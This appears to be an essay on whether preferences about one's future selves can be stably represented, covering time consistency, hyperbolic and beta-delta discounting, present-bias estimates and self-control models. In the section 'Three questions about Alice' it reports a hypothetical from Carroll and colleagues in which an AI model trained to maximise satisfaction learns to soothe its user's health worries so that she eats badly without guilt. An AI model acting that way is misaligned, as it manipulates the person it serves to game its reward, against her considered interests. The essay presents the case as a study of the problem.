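# Can preferences about one's future selves be stably represented?

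## What it means for preferences to be stably represented

People make many choices on behalf of the people they will later be, as when they save for retirement or sign a long contract. Economists and philosophers who study such choices usually describe a person by what she prefers, and they write her preferences down as a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes in which a preferred outcome gets a higher number. This works smoothly as long as the preferences hold still. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a simple case in which they do not. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better, which is to include refusing any request for unhealthy food that she makes in future. Some time later she tells the assistant to disregard all that and order her fast food. If the assistant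 refuses, it follows the earlier Alice against the later one, and if it places the order, it does the reverse. (A friend or a doctor to whom Alice had given the same instruction would be in the same position.)

### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and compares one thing with another. Alice has a preference in this sense if she would rather have a burger than a salad tonight, but not if she merely likes fast food.

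A utility function u represents a person's preferences if u(X) > u(Y) exactly when she prefers X to Y. Only the order of the numbers matters. If she prefers a burger to a salad, we can assign them 2 and 1, or equally well 200 and 1. The numbers don't indicate how strongly she prefers the burger, how much pleasure it would give her, or why she wants it. Economists try to measure strength of preference from choices between gambles, but this requires further assumptions.

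A person's preferences have a utility function only if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, she ranks X at least as high as Z. The encyclopedia mentions somebody who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. A utility function cannot represent this gap in her preferences because it assigns each option one number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

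A time-indexed utility function, written uₜ, is the utility function a person has at time t. When Alice gives her instruction, she has u₀, which ranks "the assistant refuses on that later evening" above "the assistant orders the food". When the evening comes, she has u₁, which reverses the ranking. Each ranking is consistent on its own, but no single function of those two outcomes can agree with both, because each outcome would need a higher number than the other.

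One could always write down the function that describes Alice's preferences at each date, u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on. This list would be correct but useless in advance, since nobody can fill in u₅ before time 5. A stable representation requires either one function that applies at every date or a function that changes by a fixed rule, so that someone who knew the rule and the date could work out what Alice will want.

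### Why a choice may change

The switch from u₀ to u₁ could have several causes, and the two functions do not show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives examples that distinguish them. In one, a person buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, then stops believing it and buys something else. She still wants healthy teeth as much as before, and only her information has changed.

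A person prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow, but also prefers two apples in 51 days to one apple in 50. When day 50 arrives, she may well take the single apple because the reward is now closer, even though she has learned nothing new about apples.

A person can also tire of her favourite mustard and come to prefer another brand, even though she has learned nothing new about mustard and no reward has drawn nearer. Preference drift here means this kind of change in what a person basically wants. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, insist that such changes are real and that new information does not explain all of them away. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that a change in values can be gradual or abrupt, lasting or brief, and can have an external cause, an internal cause, or no particular cause.

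The sorting matters because a helper would respond differently in each case. If the toothpaste buyer's new belief is false, she would presumably like to be told. The apple eater might be grateful for a locked pantry. The mustard eater needs only the other jar. Alice's two requests fit all of these stories. Her doctor may have told her that the danger is over, she may be hungry with the food half an hour away, or she may no longer care about her health as she once did. Carroll and colleagues use a single variable, the person's "cognitive state", to cover preferences, beliefs and emotions. That is convenient for a formal model, but it means that only the accompanying story explains what caused the switch. They acknowledge that changing the story while keeping the same mathematics can make an influence look welcome or objectionable.

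### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Distance and drift are easy to confuse from outside, because in both cases the person does something other than what she planned. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) gives a method for telling many such cases apart, using two dated rewards and three comparisons.

| Comparison | Date of judging | Sooner reward | Later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
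| Today's choice | today | $100 today | $105 in one week |
| The plan | today | $100 in four weeks | $105 in five weeks |
| The later choice | four weeks from today | $100 on that day | $105 one week after |

The plan and the later choice concern the same two payments on the same calendar dates. Only the date of judging differs.

- **Stationarity** holds when today's choice matches the plan: judged on one date, the ranking of two dated outcomes stays the same when both are postponed equally.
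- **Time invariance** holds when today's choice matches the later choice: the ranking depends on how far away the outcomes are, and the calendar date of judging makes no difference.
- **Time consistency** holds when the plan matches the later choice: the ranking of two dated outcomes stays the same as the date of judging moves forward.

Any two of these three properties imply the third. If today's choice matches both the plan and the later choice, then the plan must match the later choice. The same reasoning works for the other two pairs.

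Halevy's proof makes the same moves for any amounts and dates. Write (x, s) for x dollars paid in week s, and ~₀ or ~₄ for indifference judged in week 0 or week 4. Suppose that in week 0 a person is indifferent between x dollars after a delay of 4 + a weeks and y dollars after a delay of 4 + b weeks:

(x, 4 + a) ~₀ (y, 4 + b)

Stationarity allows both payments to move four weeks closer while the date of judging stays put:

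(x, a) ~₀ (y, b)

Time invariance then allows everything to move four weeks later, the date of judging included:

(x, 4 + a) ~₄ (y, 4 + b)

The first and third lines contain the same payments judged on two different dates, and their agreement is time consistency.

A woman might prefer $100 today to $105 next week, but plan to wait for the $105 when the payments are four and five weeks away. Her preferences are not stationary. If they are time invariant, meaning that her attitude to delay never changes, then in four weeks she will break her plan and take the $100, while sincerely planning to wait next time. A single hyperbolic curve of value against delay, steep at first and then flat, describes her for life with constant parameters, even though she abandons every plan of this kind that she makes.

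Her neighbour treats near and distant pairs alike on any given day, so a questionnaire filled in on one afternoon would show no inconsistency. But his patience is shrinking. Today he would wait for the $105 in both comparisons, and in four weeks he will wait in neither. He breaks his plan too, but because his parameters have changed. Somebody with the right curve could forecast the woman's choices years ahead, while forecasting the neighbour's would also require a rule for how his patience declines, if there is one.

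Halevy looked for both types among first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between $100 and amounts from $99 to $110 paid a week later, and four weeks afterwards they chose again. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 35% satisfied all three properties. Ten per cent were time invariant without being stationary, like the woman, and 21% were stationary without being time invariant, like the neighbour. Another 13% kept to their plans although neither of the other properties held, and the remaining 21% satisfied none of the three. So the plan-breaker with constant parameters, who dominates the theoretical literature, was the rarer of the two types. (Only three of the twelve students in her group even erred in her direction, towards the immediate payment.)

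The exact shares are less certain than the existence of both types. Amounts rose in one-dollar steps, so a student who began to prefer waiting at $104 on one occasion and at $105 on the other counted as having changed. Ignoring one-dollar differences raises the share satisfying all three properties to 48%. It would also be wrong to count all the neighbours as cases of drift. Ten of the 25 students in that group had refused to wait for any amount on at least one of the lists with immediate payment, and Halevy suggests that such people may have been short of cash.

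In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives another reason for care. Suppose somebody enjoys a glass of wine now and then but not every day. She had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and is certain to have some in nine days. She prefers to have wine today and not to have it on day ten. When day ten comes, she still prefers none, so she agrees with her earlier self. Yet she violates stationarity and time invariance, even though her taste for wine has not changed. The comparisons treat each dated reward in isolation, but the value of a glass to her depends on whether she drinks on the days around it.

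Schwarz concludes that Halevy's definition of time invariance relies on the tacit assumption that what a person gets on one date does not affect the value of what she gets on another. Halevy says he does not assume this, but Schwarz seems to be right. Halevy's proof is still valid, but when the options are whole histories, including past days, time consistency and a suitably adjusted time invariance no longer imply stationarity. So if someone's preferences over single rewards violate time invariance, that is weak evidence that her basic wants have changed.

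### Why stability is worth having

The most obvious reason to care about stability is that it helps with prediction. If the same function or rule will still hold next year, last year's choices are good evidence about next year's.

The benefit is more exact for planning. An exponential discounter marks a reward down by the same percentage for each further day of delay. Her preferences are stationary, and if the percentage never changes, they are also time consistent. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* explain that she can work out the best plan for her whole life at the start without worrying that a later self will overturn it. She may still act differently when she learns something new, but the plan can allow for that beforehand (if the job falls through, sell the car), and the passage of time alone does not change it. By contrast, the viewer in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental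 Rationality* (2017) plans to stream one episode of a show during a coffee break. The plan is sound by her preferences when she makes it, but after watching the episode she prefers to watch another.

Stable preferences also protect against loss. Suppose somebody who holds A pays 10 cents to swap it for B, and later pays 10 cents to swap back. She has the A she started with and 20 cents less. Philosophers developed this argument mainly against preferences that run in a circle at a single time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. She pays a dealer 10 cents to trade A for C, another 10 to trade C for B, and another 10 to trade B for A. She is back with her first stamp, 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can begin again. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses arguments of this type to defend every axiom of expected utility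 theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty.

The argument is much weaker for preferences that change over time. The stamp collector's preferences are circular at every moment, while the mustard eater's never are. If she pays to exchange one brand for another in March, then pays to change back in June because her old taste has returned, she has paid twice to end up with the original brand, but in between she ate mustard that she liked. Similarly, drivers who pay to switch between winter and summer tyres each year don't think they have been swindled.

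The swaps look foolish in a narrower case, where nothing of value happens between them and the person could have foreseen the second when she agreed to the first. Both of her selves would then rather have kept A and the 20 cents they wasted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* uses the term "dynamic choice problems" for situations in which each choice seems well suited to a person's concerns but the series of choices serves those concerns badly.

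Even then, a person may be able to avoid exploitation. According to *Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books*, a dealer can exploit a logically competent person only if she decides each matter as it comes up instead of settling them all together. So if she wants the convenience of deciding piecemeal, her preferences should meet the constraints. But settling everything together is hard for a person whose tastes change, because Monday's self would have to decide Tuesday's trade for a Tuesday self who disagrees with her and can still make the trade herself.

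### Three questions about Alice

Whether a stable description of Alice exists is a question of fact. Perhaps she reliably wants healthy food when she thinks ahead and fast food when she is hungry, and one fixed curve describes both. The assistant could then predict her request for fast food to the hour, but that would give it no grounds for granting or refusing the request. That decision depends on whether her preferences when she gave the instruction or her preferences when she revokes it ought to count, which is an ethical question.

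Acting on the description raises a separate issue, since the action may change Alice. In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of her story, developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than urging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and Alice eats badly, without guilt, and is truly satisfied. The assistant's conduct fully matches her final preferences, but the Alice who first asked for help might well be horrified.

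## Hyperbolic discounting and reversals of preference

The woman who plans to wait for $105 and then takes the $100 breaks her plan because of the shape of her discount curve, which describes how much less she values a reward the later it comes. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out which shape would let her keep her plans. He imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over a period, knows exactly what she will want and have, and is free to revise her plan. He asked whether she would follow the plan, given that nothing would surprise her.

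### Which discount functions keep a plan intact

Strotz's consumer multiplies the utility of each day's consumption by a weight and adds up the results. The weight, λ, depends only on the delay between the day she judges and the day she consumes, and λ(0) = 1. Strotz contrasts this with a weight attached to a calendar date. Someone may care especially about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, and that reason is as strong in June as the day before, whereas a weight that depends on delay changes as the date approaches.

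Take two future days, s and t, with t the later. On day 0 the weight of day t relative to day s is λ(t)/λ(s). When she judges again on day s, that day has become the present, and the relative weight of day t is λ(t − s). She will confirm her plan only if the two are equal:

λ(t) / λ(s) = λ(t − s), or λ(t) = λ(s) × λ(t − s)

Now let s be 1. Then λ(t) = λ(1) × λ(t − 1), so each further day of delay multiplies the weight by the same number. If we call that number δ, we get

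λ(t) = δᵗ

which is exponential discounting. Any exponential function also passes the test, since δᵗ/δˢ = δᵗ⁻ˢ. Strotz's own proof is in continuous time, but he explains it with whole years: the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

Suppose somebody has $84 to spend over three days, and the utility of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what she is already spending that day. Her best plan divides the money in proportion to the weight she gives each day. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, she plans to spend $48, $24 and $12. On the second day she has $36 left, applies the weights 1 and ½ to the remaining days, and again plans to spend $24 and $12. With weights of 1, ½ and ½, she plans to spend $42, $21 and $21. But on the second day she has $42 left, and applying the weights 1 and ½ leads her to spend $28 and leave $14. She ends up spending $42,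 $28 and $14, a plan she would not have chosen at the start.

Strotz calls a person whose discount weights will lead her to revise her plans a spendthrift if she does not foresee the revision. He thinks a rational person could have these weights, but would take the coming conflict between her present and later preferences into account.

The theorem applies only to people who discount by delay alone and who value each day separately. Someone who assigns weights to calendar dates rather than to delays can keep her plans whatever pattern those weights follow. The theorem also does not cover Schwarz's occasional wine drinker.

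### The hyperbolic curve

Strotz's theorem leaves open which weights people use. The psychologist George Ainslie argued in the 1970s for a hyperbolic curve, like that of the woman who takes the $100, and James Mazur later fitted a simple formula for it to the choices of pigeons:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay, and k measures how quickly the value falls. In one example, k is 0.2 a day and the choice is between 50 on some date and 100 ten days later.

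| Days until the smaller reward | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.1 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

A month ahead, a hyperbolic discounter prefers a reward of 100 to a smaller, earlier reward of 50. Five days before the smaller reward is due, she values the two equally, and from then on she prefers the 50. Her preference reverses even though her discount parameter, k, stays at 0.2 throughout.

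The date of the switch follows from setting the two values equal. For a smaller reward S, a larger reward L and a gap of g days between them, it falls

Sg / (L − S) − 1/k

days before the smaller reward. Here that is 10 − 5 = 5. If k were 0.05, the formula would give minus ten, which means that she would never come to prefer the 50. So a hyperbolic discounter does not reverse every choice she plans. She reverses those in which the larger reward is not large enough to make up for the gap once the smaller one is close.

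The reversal happens because her rate of discounting falls with distance. At delay D she discounts a reward at a rate of k/(1 + kD) a day, which is 20% at no delay, 10% at five days and just under 3% at thirty. An exponential discounter who discounts rewards by more than half over ten days would also take 50 now over 100 in ten days. But she would apply the same discount to the ten days that begin a month from now, so she would still prefer the 50 when both rewards are a month further away. She is very impatient, but the preference she states in advance would match her later choice.

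### The beta-delta model

Economists mostly use a simpler formula that is easier to combine with the rest of their theory. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 and David Laibson applied it to individual saving in 1997. A person who faces a series of outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on values it at

U = u(x₀) + β [δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + δ³u(x₃) + …]

The factor δ is the ordinary exponential discount factor. The factor β applies once to every delayed outcome, so a β below 1 gives extra weight to the present, which is called present bias. If β is 1, the formula reduces to the exponential one. The person who overspent her $84 had a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1.

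Consider a task that costs 6 units of utility on the day she does it and brings 7 the day after, and let δ be 1. Judged a day ahead, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so β multiplies both:

β × (−6 + 7) = β

This is positive, so she plans to do the task. When the day comes, the cost is immediate, and she values the task at −6 + 7β. With β = 0.75 that is −0.75, and she drops it. With β = 0.938 it is about 0.57, and she does it. (Both values of β are pooled estimates from experiments, discussed below.) She does the task only if β is above 6/7, or roughly 0.857. Present bias therefore matters most for tasks whose benefit only slightly exceeds their cost. If the benefit were 12 instead of 7, she would do the task at any β above 0.5.

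Under the hyperbolic curve, the preference reversed five days before the smaller reward was due, but in the beta-delta model it reverses only when that reward becomes immediate. A researcher who uses the beta-delta model must therefore decide how long the present lasts. It may be short, since Ned Augenblick found in 2018 that a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias.

### How economists estimate beta

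*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) describes a typical version of the older method, which uses prices. An experimenter asks what amount today would be as good as $50 in a month, and then what amount in a month would be as good as $50 in two months. Someone who answers $40 and then $45 demands more compensation for a month's wait when it begins now than when it begins in a month. Researchers usually interpret this as present bias.

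One difficulty with such questions is that the utility of money may not rise in proportion to the amount. If the second $20 matters less to a person than the first, she has a reason to spread money over time that has nothing to do with patience. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger designed the convex time budget to separate this reason from patience. The subject divides a sum between a sooner and a later date, and what she leaves for the later date earns interest. The experimenter varies the interest rate, the gap between the dates, and whether the sooner date is today. Her response to the interest rate shows how readily she shifts money between dates, her response to the length of the gap gives δ, and any extra pull towards the sooner date when it is today gives β.

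In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used this method. They conclude that people are present-biased on average, that estimates vary widely between studies, and that the kind of reward accounts for more of this variation than anything else. In their 2019 working paper, the pooled β is 0.95 across all studies, 0.98 for money (not statistically distinguishable from 1), and 0.88 for effort, meaning tedious work that subjects allocate between dates.

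These averages may overstate present bias, because researchers who expect a β below 1 may be slower to write up a result above 1. Small studies produce estimates scattered widely on both sides of the true value, so if those above 1 go unpublished, the less precise published estimates will tend to lie further below 1. One correction fits a line relating the estimates to their precision and uses it to estimate the β that a perfectly precise study would find. Imai and colleagues applied this and two other corrections. For money, all three give values between 0.98 and 1. For effort, two give 0.90 and 0.93, but the fitted line gives 0.99, which would leave almost no present bias to explain. They settle on 0.90 to 0.93, but with only nine effort studies in the sample, it's hard to be confident about that choice.

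In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) pooled a larger set of 86 studies and found a stronger result. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For non-monetary rewards, where they found no evidence of selective reporting, they estimated it at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). In the example above, the task would get done at any β in the interval for money, while the upper end of the interval for other rewards is almost exactly the β below which the task stops being worthwhile.

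The non-monetary studies may not be free of selective reporting. Imai and colleagues found stronger signs of it in studies of effort than in studies of money. *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, a Charles University thesis covering 1,050 estimates from 130 studies (simple average 0.919), also finds it mainly in field studies and studies of real effort. But Cheung and colleagues find that present bias is weaker for effort than for other non-monetary rewards, such as real consumption. So even if the effort studies exaggerate present bias, the low average for non-monetary rewards does not depend on them alone.

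### Other reasons for the same choices

A β below 1 summarizes a person's choices, but things other than present bias can produce those choices. The most obvious problem is with experiments that use money, because people do not consume money when they receive it. Suppose an experimenter offers a student $100 today or $105 next week, and she can borrow from her sister without interest. She should choose the $105 however impatient she is, because she can borrow $100 if she wants to spend it tonight. Her choice then depends on the terms of her sister's loan. Augenblick and colleagues point out that if people can borrow and save freely, their choices between dated payments should reveal only the interest rates available to them outside the laboratory.

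This argument undermines both kinds of result. A β near 1 for money may come from people who treat money sensibly but are strongly present-biased about food or work, and a low β may come from people who are short of cash this week. Yet few subjects seem to reason as the argument requires. Augenblick and colleagues cite an experiment in which Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams explained the borrowing argument to subjects in full and gave them the outside interest rates, which changed their answers only slightly. Measures based on money also predict some behaviour outside the laboratory, and nobody has fully explained why.

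Later payments are also less certain, because an experimenter who promises cash next month may not deliver it. Augenblick and colleagues report that present bias over money nearly vanished, on average, in several studies that took care to make later payments reliable and equally easy to collect. They also describe an experiment in which Andreoni and Sprenger varied the certainty of payments. When the sooner payment was certain and the later one had an 80% chance of arriving, subjects preferred the sooner one. When the chances were 50% and 40%, they appeared more patient, although the later payment was still four-fifths as likely as the sooner one. The certainty seems to have attracted them, and in ordinary life immediate payments are usually the more certain ones.

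Uncertainty can even generate the hyperbolic curve exactly, in someone who keeps all her plans. Halevy cites a 1998 argument by Peter Sozou along these lines. Imagine a person who does not mind waiting at all but who thinks that whoever promised the money might disappear. She believes that there is some constant daily risk of this, and she doesn't know how large it is. If her uncertainty about the risk follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 a day, the chance that a promise survives D days is

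1 / (1 + 0.2D)

which is Mazur's formula with k = 0.2. Asked today, she gives the same answers as the person in the table: 50 now over 100 in ten days, but 100 in forty days over 50 in thirty. Thirty days pass and the payer is still there. She concludes that the risk is probably low, and her estimate of it drops from 0.2 to about 0.03 a day. The chance that the 100 will arrive in ten more days is now 78%, so it is worth 78 to her. She waits for it, as she had planned to. An experimenter who saw only her first set of answers could not have told her apart from a person who was going to take the 50.

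*Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* claims more generally that for any non-exponential discounting model, a distinct time-consistent model fits the same observed behaviour. It also suggests that a hyperbola-like curve may simply be an easier way for the brain to handle exponential discounting combined with the risk of death.

The difficulty of calculating delayed values is enough to make discounting look hyperbolic, even where there is no risk. Suppose a person would, on reflection, discount by 1% a day. By that standard $100 is worth $99 after one day, $74 after thirty and $5 after three hundred. She finds this hard to work out, so she cautiously names a figure halfway between the right answer and $50, which gives about $75, $62 and $27. An immediate $100 needs no calculation, and she values it at $100. Her valuations therefore fall by a quarter over the first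 day and very slowly afterwards, and a researcher who fitted a curve to them would report severe present bias. She may act on these errors too, for instance by taking $80 now over $100 in ten days, which she guesses to be worth about $70 although by her own standard it is worth $90. In this case, help with the calculation would be more useful to her than a commitment device that restricts her later choices.

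Many studies also ask all their questions in one session, which tests stationarity but not whether people keep to their plans. Someone who gets paid in four weeks may take $100 today over a larger sum next week because she needs the money now, yet prefer to wait the extra week for the larger sum if the $100 would come after her salary arrives. Her two answers look like a reversal, but when the four weeks are up she has her salary and waits, as she said she would.

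Halevy's second round of choices avoids this problem. To help students trust that they would be paid, he ran the experiment in their regular classes, and most had seen classmates collect their money before making their own choices. In the main experiment, a coin toss determined whether the earlier or the later answer would count, so a student might have repeated her first answer just to be sure of what she would get. Halevy therefore tested another 59 students who did not know that they would face the same kind of choice again, and found much the same pattern. After allowing for perceived risk and shortage of cash, he still found a substantial gap between the students whose choices were stationary and those who kept their plans.

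### Plans to work and the work itself

Halevy's rewards were still money. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger gave the same kind of repeated choice to 102 people recruited at the University of California, Berkeley, but asked them to divide up work. The two jobs, dull by design, were transcribing rows of blurry, meaningless Greek letters by clicking on an on-screen keyboard and completing lines in a Tetris game. A single task took a little under a minute. Everybody who finished the seven-week study received $100 in the last week, so subjects could choose only when to do the work. They could not borrow or save tasks outside the experiment.

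In week 1, each subject divided tasks between week 2 and week 3 at five different exchange rates. At one rate, each task she did in week 2 replaced one and a half tasks in week 3, and at another it replaced only half a task. In week 2 she made the same divisions again, with the week 2 tasks now due that day. The computer then picked one of her decisions at random, and she had to carry it out. Every week, before making any decisions, subjects also did a fixed minimum of both jobs, so that they knew what the work was like and had to log on whatever they chose.

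Comparing the two sets of decisions tests time consistency directly. The 80 subjects in the main analysis of the 2013 working paper allocated an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when they planned a week ahead and 24.1 when the day arrived, putting off about 9% of the work they had planned. The estimate of β for effort is 0.888, with a standard error of 0.033. Many of the same people also divided cash between dates in the laboratory, where the estimate of β was 0.974. For the choices with a three-week gap alone, it was 0.988, which Augenblick and colleagues could not distinguish from 1. The 2015 journal version of *Working over Time* again describes the inconsistency over money as very limited.

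In a later part of the study, Augenblick and colleagues found that the subjects who had put off more work were also more willing to bind themselves to their initial plans. They use this result to answer the objection that the subjects only misjudged how busy they would be. People who regularly expect next week to be quieter than this one will postpone work even without present bias, because they have learned something new, not because their preferences have changed. But someone who merely keeps running into busy weeks would have little reason to bind herself to a plan, since she would do better to stay flexible.

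The size of the estimate could still be wrong. Each decision in week 2 had only a 9% chance of being the one that counted, so subjects who postponed work would probably never have had to do it anyway. Reddinger (2025) studied this problem with workers who divided thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days in advance and once when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when the decision was certain to take effect. If that result holds up, experiments that implement only one of many decisions will tend to understate how strongly people favour the present when their choices are certain to take effect.

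The averages also hide differences between people. In the 2013 analysis, 56% of subjects were present-biased about effort, but 29% showed the opposite pattern, doing more work on the day than they had planned. A subject's β for money was almost uncorrelated with her β for effort (−0.05), although a cruder yes-or-no measure, applied to both halves of the study, does show a modest link. So a β that describes one person probably has to be specific to a kind of reward. Watching how Alice handles her savings would be little help in forecasting her evening request for fast food.

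## Self-control and conflict between present and later selves

Alice's exact β for food is not enough to predict what she will do, because her behavior also depends on what she expects to want later. If she knows she will crave a burger tonight, she may eat early or delete the delivery app, but if she believes she will want a salad, she has no reason to do either.

### What people believe about their own later beta

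In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin compare two people with the same β, which is below 1, who differ only in their forecasts of their future β. The sophisticated person knows that her β will stay the same on every later day. The naive person believes that her β will be 1 from tomorrow on, so she expects to carry out whatever she plans now.

Suppose a woman has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that week's film to do it. She values the four films, in order, at 3, 5, 8 and 13. The report brings the same later benefit whichever Saturday she writes it, so only the missed film matters. If β is ½ and δ is 1, she counts a film she would miss today at its full value and a film she would miss later at half its value.

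| Week | Film missed | If she is naive | If she is sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 now against 2.5 in week 2, so she waits | 3 now against 2.5 in week 2, so she waits |
| 2 | 5 | 5 now against 4 in week 3, so she waits | 5 now against 6.5 in week 4, so she writes |
| 3 | 8 | 8 now against 6.5 in week 4, so she waits | already finished |
| 4 | 13 | she has to write | already finished |

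The sophisticated woman reasons backwards. She sees that she would go to the film in week 3 (8 against 6.5), so in week 2 her real alternative to writing the report immediately is writing it in week 4. The naive woman believes in week 2 that she will write it in week 3, and she makes the same mistake every week. Somebody with a β of 1 would have written the report in week 1.

Foresight does not always help. Suppose the same woman has a free ticket to one of the four films, so the pleasure is immediate. If she is naive, she waits until week 3, expecting to see the best film, but then gives in and sees the one worth 8. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she would give in in week 3. In week 2, waiting for that film would be worth only 4 to her, so she would see the one worth 5 instead. In week 1, waiting for the film worth 5 is worth only 2.5, so she uses her ticket right away on the worst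 film of the month. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a slight present bias can greatly harm naive people when acting is immediately unpleasant, and sophisticated people when it is immediately rewarding.

Freeman showed that the two types can be told apart by adding an opportunity that nobody uses. This can make a naive person finish later and a sophisticated person finish earlier, but never the reverse. In the film example, if the cinema were closed in week 3 and the naive woman could not write then either, she would write her report in week 2, since the only alternative would be week 4. Adding week 3 makes her delay until week 4, leaving week 3 unused. With the free ticket, a sophisticated woman who cannot go in week 2 waits until week 3 and sees the film worth 8. If week 2 becomes available, she goes in week 1.

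Most people are presumably somewhere in between. In *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a partly naive person by her true β and the β she believes she will have, which lies between the true β and 1. If the woman with the report has a true β of 0.5 and believes it will be 0.6, she still writes in week 2. If she believes it will be 0.7, she expects to write in week 3 (because 8 is less than 0.7 × 13 = 9.1), so she puts the report off and misses the best film, and knowing that she has a self-control problem doesn't help her.

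Without a deadline, the delay can go on forever. Suppose a form takes 6 units of effort to fill in, and each day without it is as bad as 1 unit of effort. A woman with a β of 0.8 prefers doing it tomorrow (0.8 × 7 = 5.6) to doing it today (6), but she would rather do it today than in two days' time (0.8 × 8 = 6.4). If she believes that her β will be 0.9 tomorrow, she expects to fill in the form then, because waiting another day would seem worse (0.9 × 7 = 6.3) than doing it immediately (6). So she waits, and the next day she reasons the same way. If she knew that her β would still be 0.8, she would realise that she might put it off again tomorrow, and she would finish today or tomorrow.

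O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any degree of naivety, however slight, there is some situation in which a person delays forever, although in any given situation someone close enough to full sophistication completes the task. They grant that deadlines and experience end many real delays, but suspect that people learn slowly and don't apply what they learn about one task to the next.

Their model also shows how offering a better option can lead a person to take none. An employee might put her savings into a company pension at once if it offered a single fund. If it offers a dozen, she plans to work out which is best, but that takes enough effort to be worth postponing by a day. She chooses her goal for its long-run benefit, but whether she ever starts depends on the effort it would take today.

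### Three ways to model the conflict

Economists have described people like her in several ways, and they disagree about what in the person is stable. The calculations above treat her on each Saturday as a separate player, who does what she then thinks is best given what she expects the later players to do. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) uses a model of this kind for sophisticated people. The parameters β and δ and the values of the films stay the same all month, but her ranking of the dates changes as each new Saturday becomes the present.

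Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed in 1981 that a person resembles an organisation with a farsighted planner and a series of doers, each of whom cares only about the day she is in charge. The planner can restrict the doers with rules, such as never borrowing to pay for a holiday, or control them through willpower, which takes effort. In Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 2006 version, the long-run self and the short-run selves enjoy the same things and differ only in how much they value the future. The planner's preferences are stable throughout. If the person eats a burger that the planner wanted to avoid, the planner still would have preferred to avoid it, but resisting took too much effort.

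Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001) need only one self. They start from a person's preferences over menus, meaning the sets of options from which she will choose later, and value a menu A at

W(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u measures how good an option is by her considered judgement, and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose u is 10 for a salad and 4 for a burger, while v is 0 for the salad and 5 for the burger. A menu with only the salad is worth 10. If both are on the menu, she picks the option with the higher u + v, which is the salad (10 against 9), but loses 5 in resisting the burger, so the menu is worth 5. If v for the burger were 7, she would eat it (11 against 10) and the menu would be worth 4. In either case she would rather have no burger on the menu. She has this preference before she sits down and never reverses it, and the same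 u and v describe her throughout.

Ordinary choices are weak evidence about which description is right, and they do not even reveal the parameters of a single model. Abbring and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about what people enjoy, any values of β and δ can reproduce a given record of choices exactly if one picks utilities to match. Even when further assumptions make β and δ identifiable in principle, researchers can usually estimate only their product, βδ, precisely. Acting early does not show that someone is patient, either. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a sophisticated student who would prefer to write her paper on Saturday but writes it on Friday night because she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday.

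Abbring and colleagues therefore suggest looking at whether people restrict their own later choices. Such data could also distinguish between some of the models. If a woman is certain that she would pick the salad, she has no reason to pay for a menu without the burger under a successive-selves model. She would pay under Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, because resisting the burger takes effort, and Thaler and Shefrin's planner would pay for the same reason. But people are seldom certain that they will resist, and someone with doubts might pay under any of the three models.

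In 1999 Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin tested the effect of distraction by asking people to memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Of those who had to remember seven digits, 63% chose the cake, compared with 41% of those who had to remember two. Fudenberg and Levine can explain this as self-control being harder when the mind is busy. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula cannot account for it if v is fixed. One could let v depend on how distracted the person is, but the formula would then lose some of the stability that made it attractive.

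### Whether people pay to bind themselves

A naive person never wants a commitment device, because she expects to behave well without one. Researchers have therefore taken demand for such devices as evidence that people have a self-control problem and know it.

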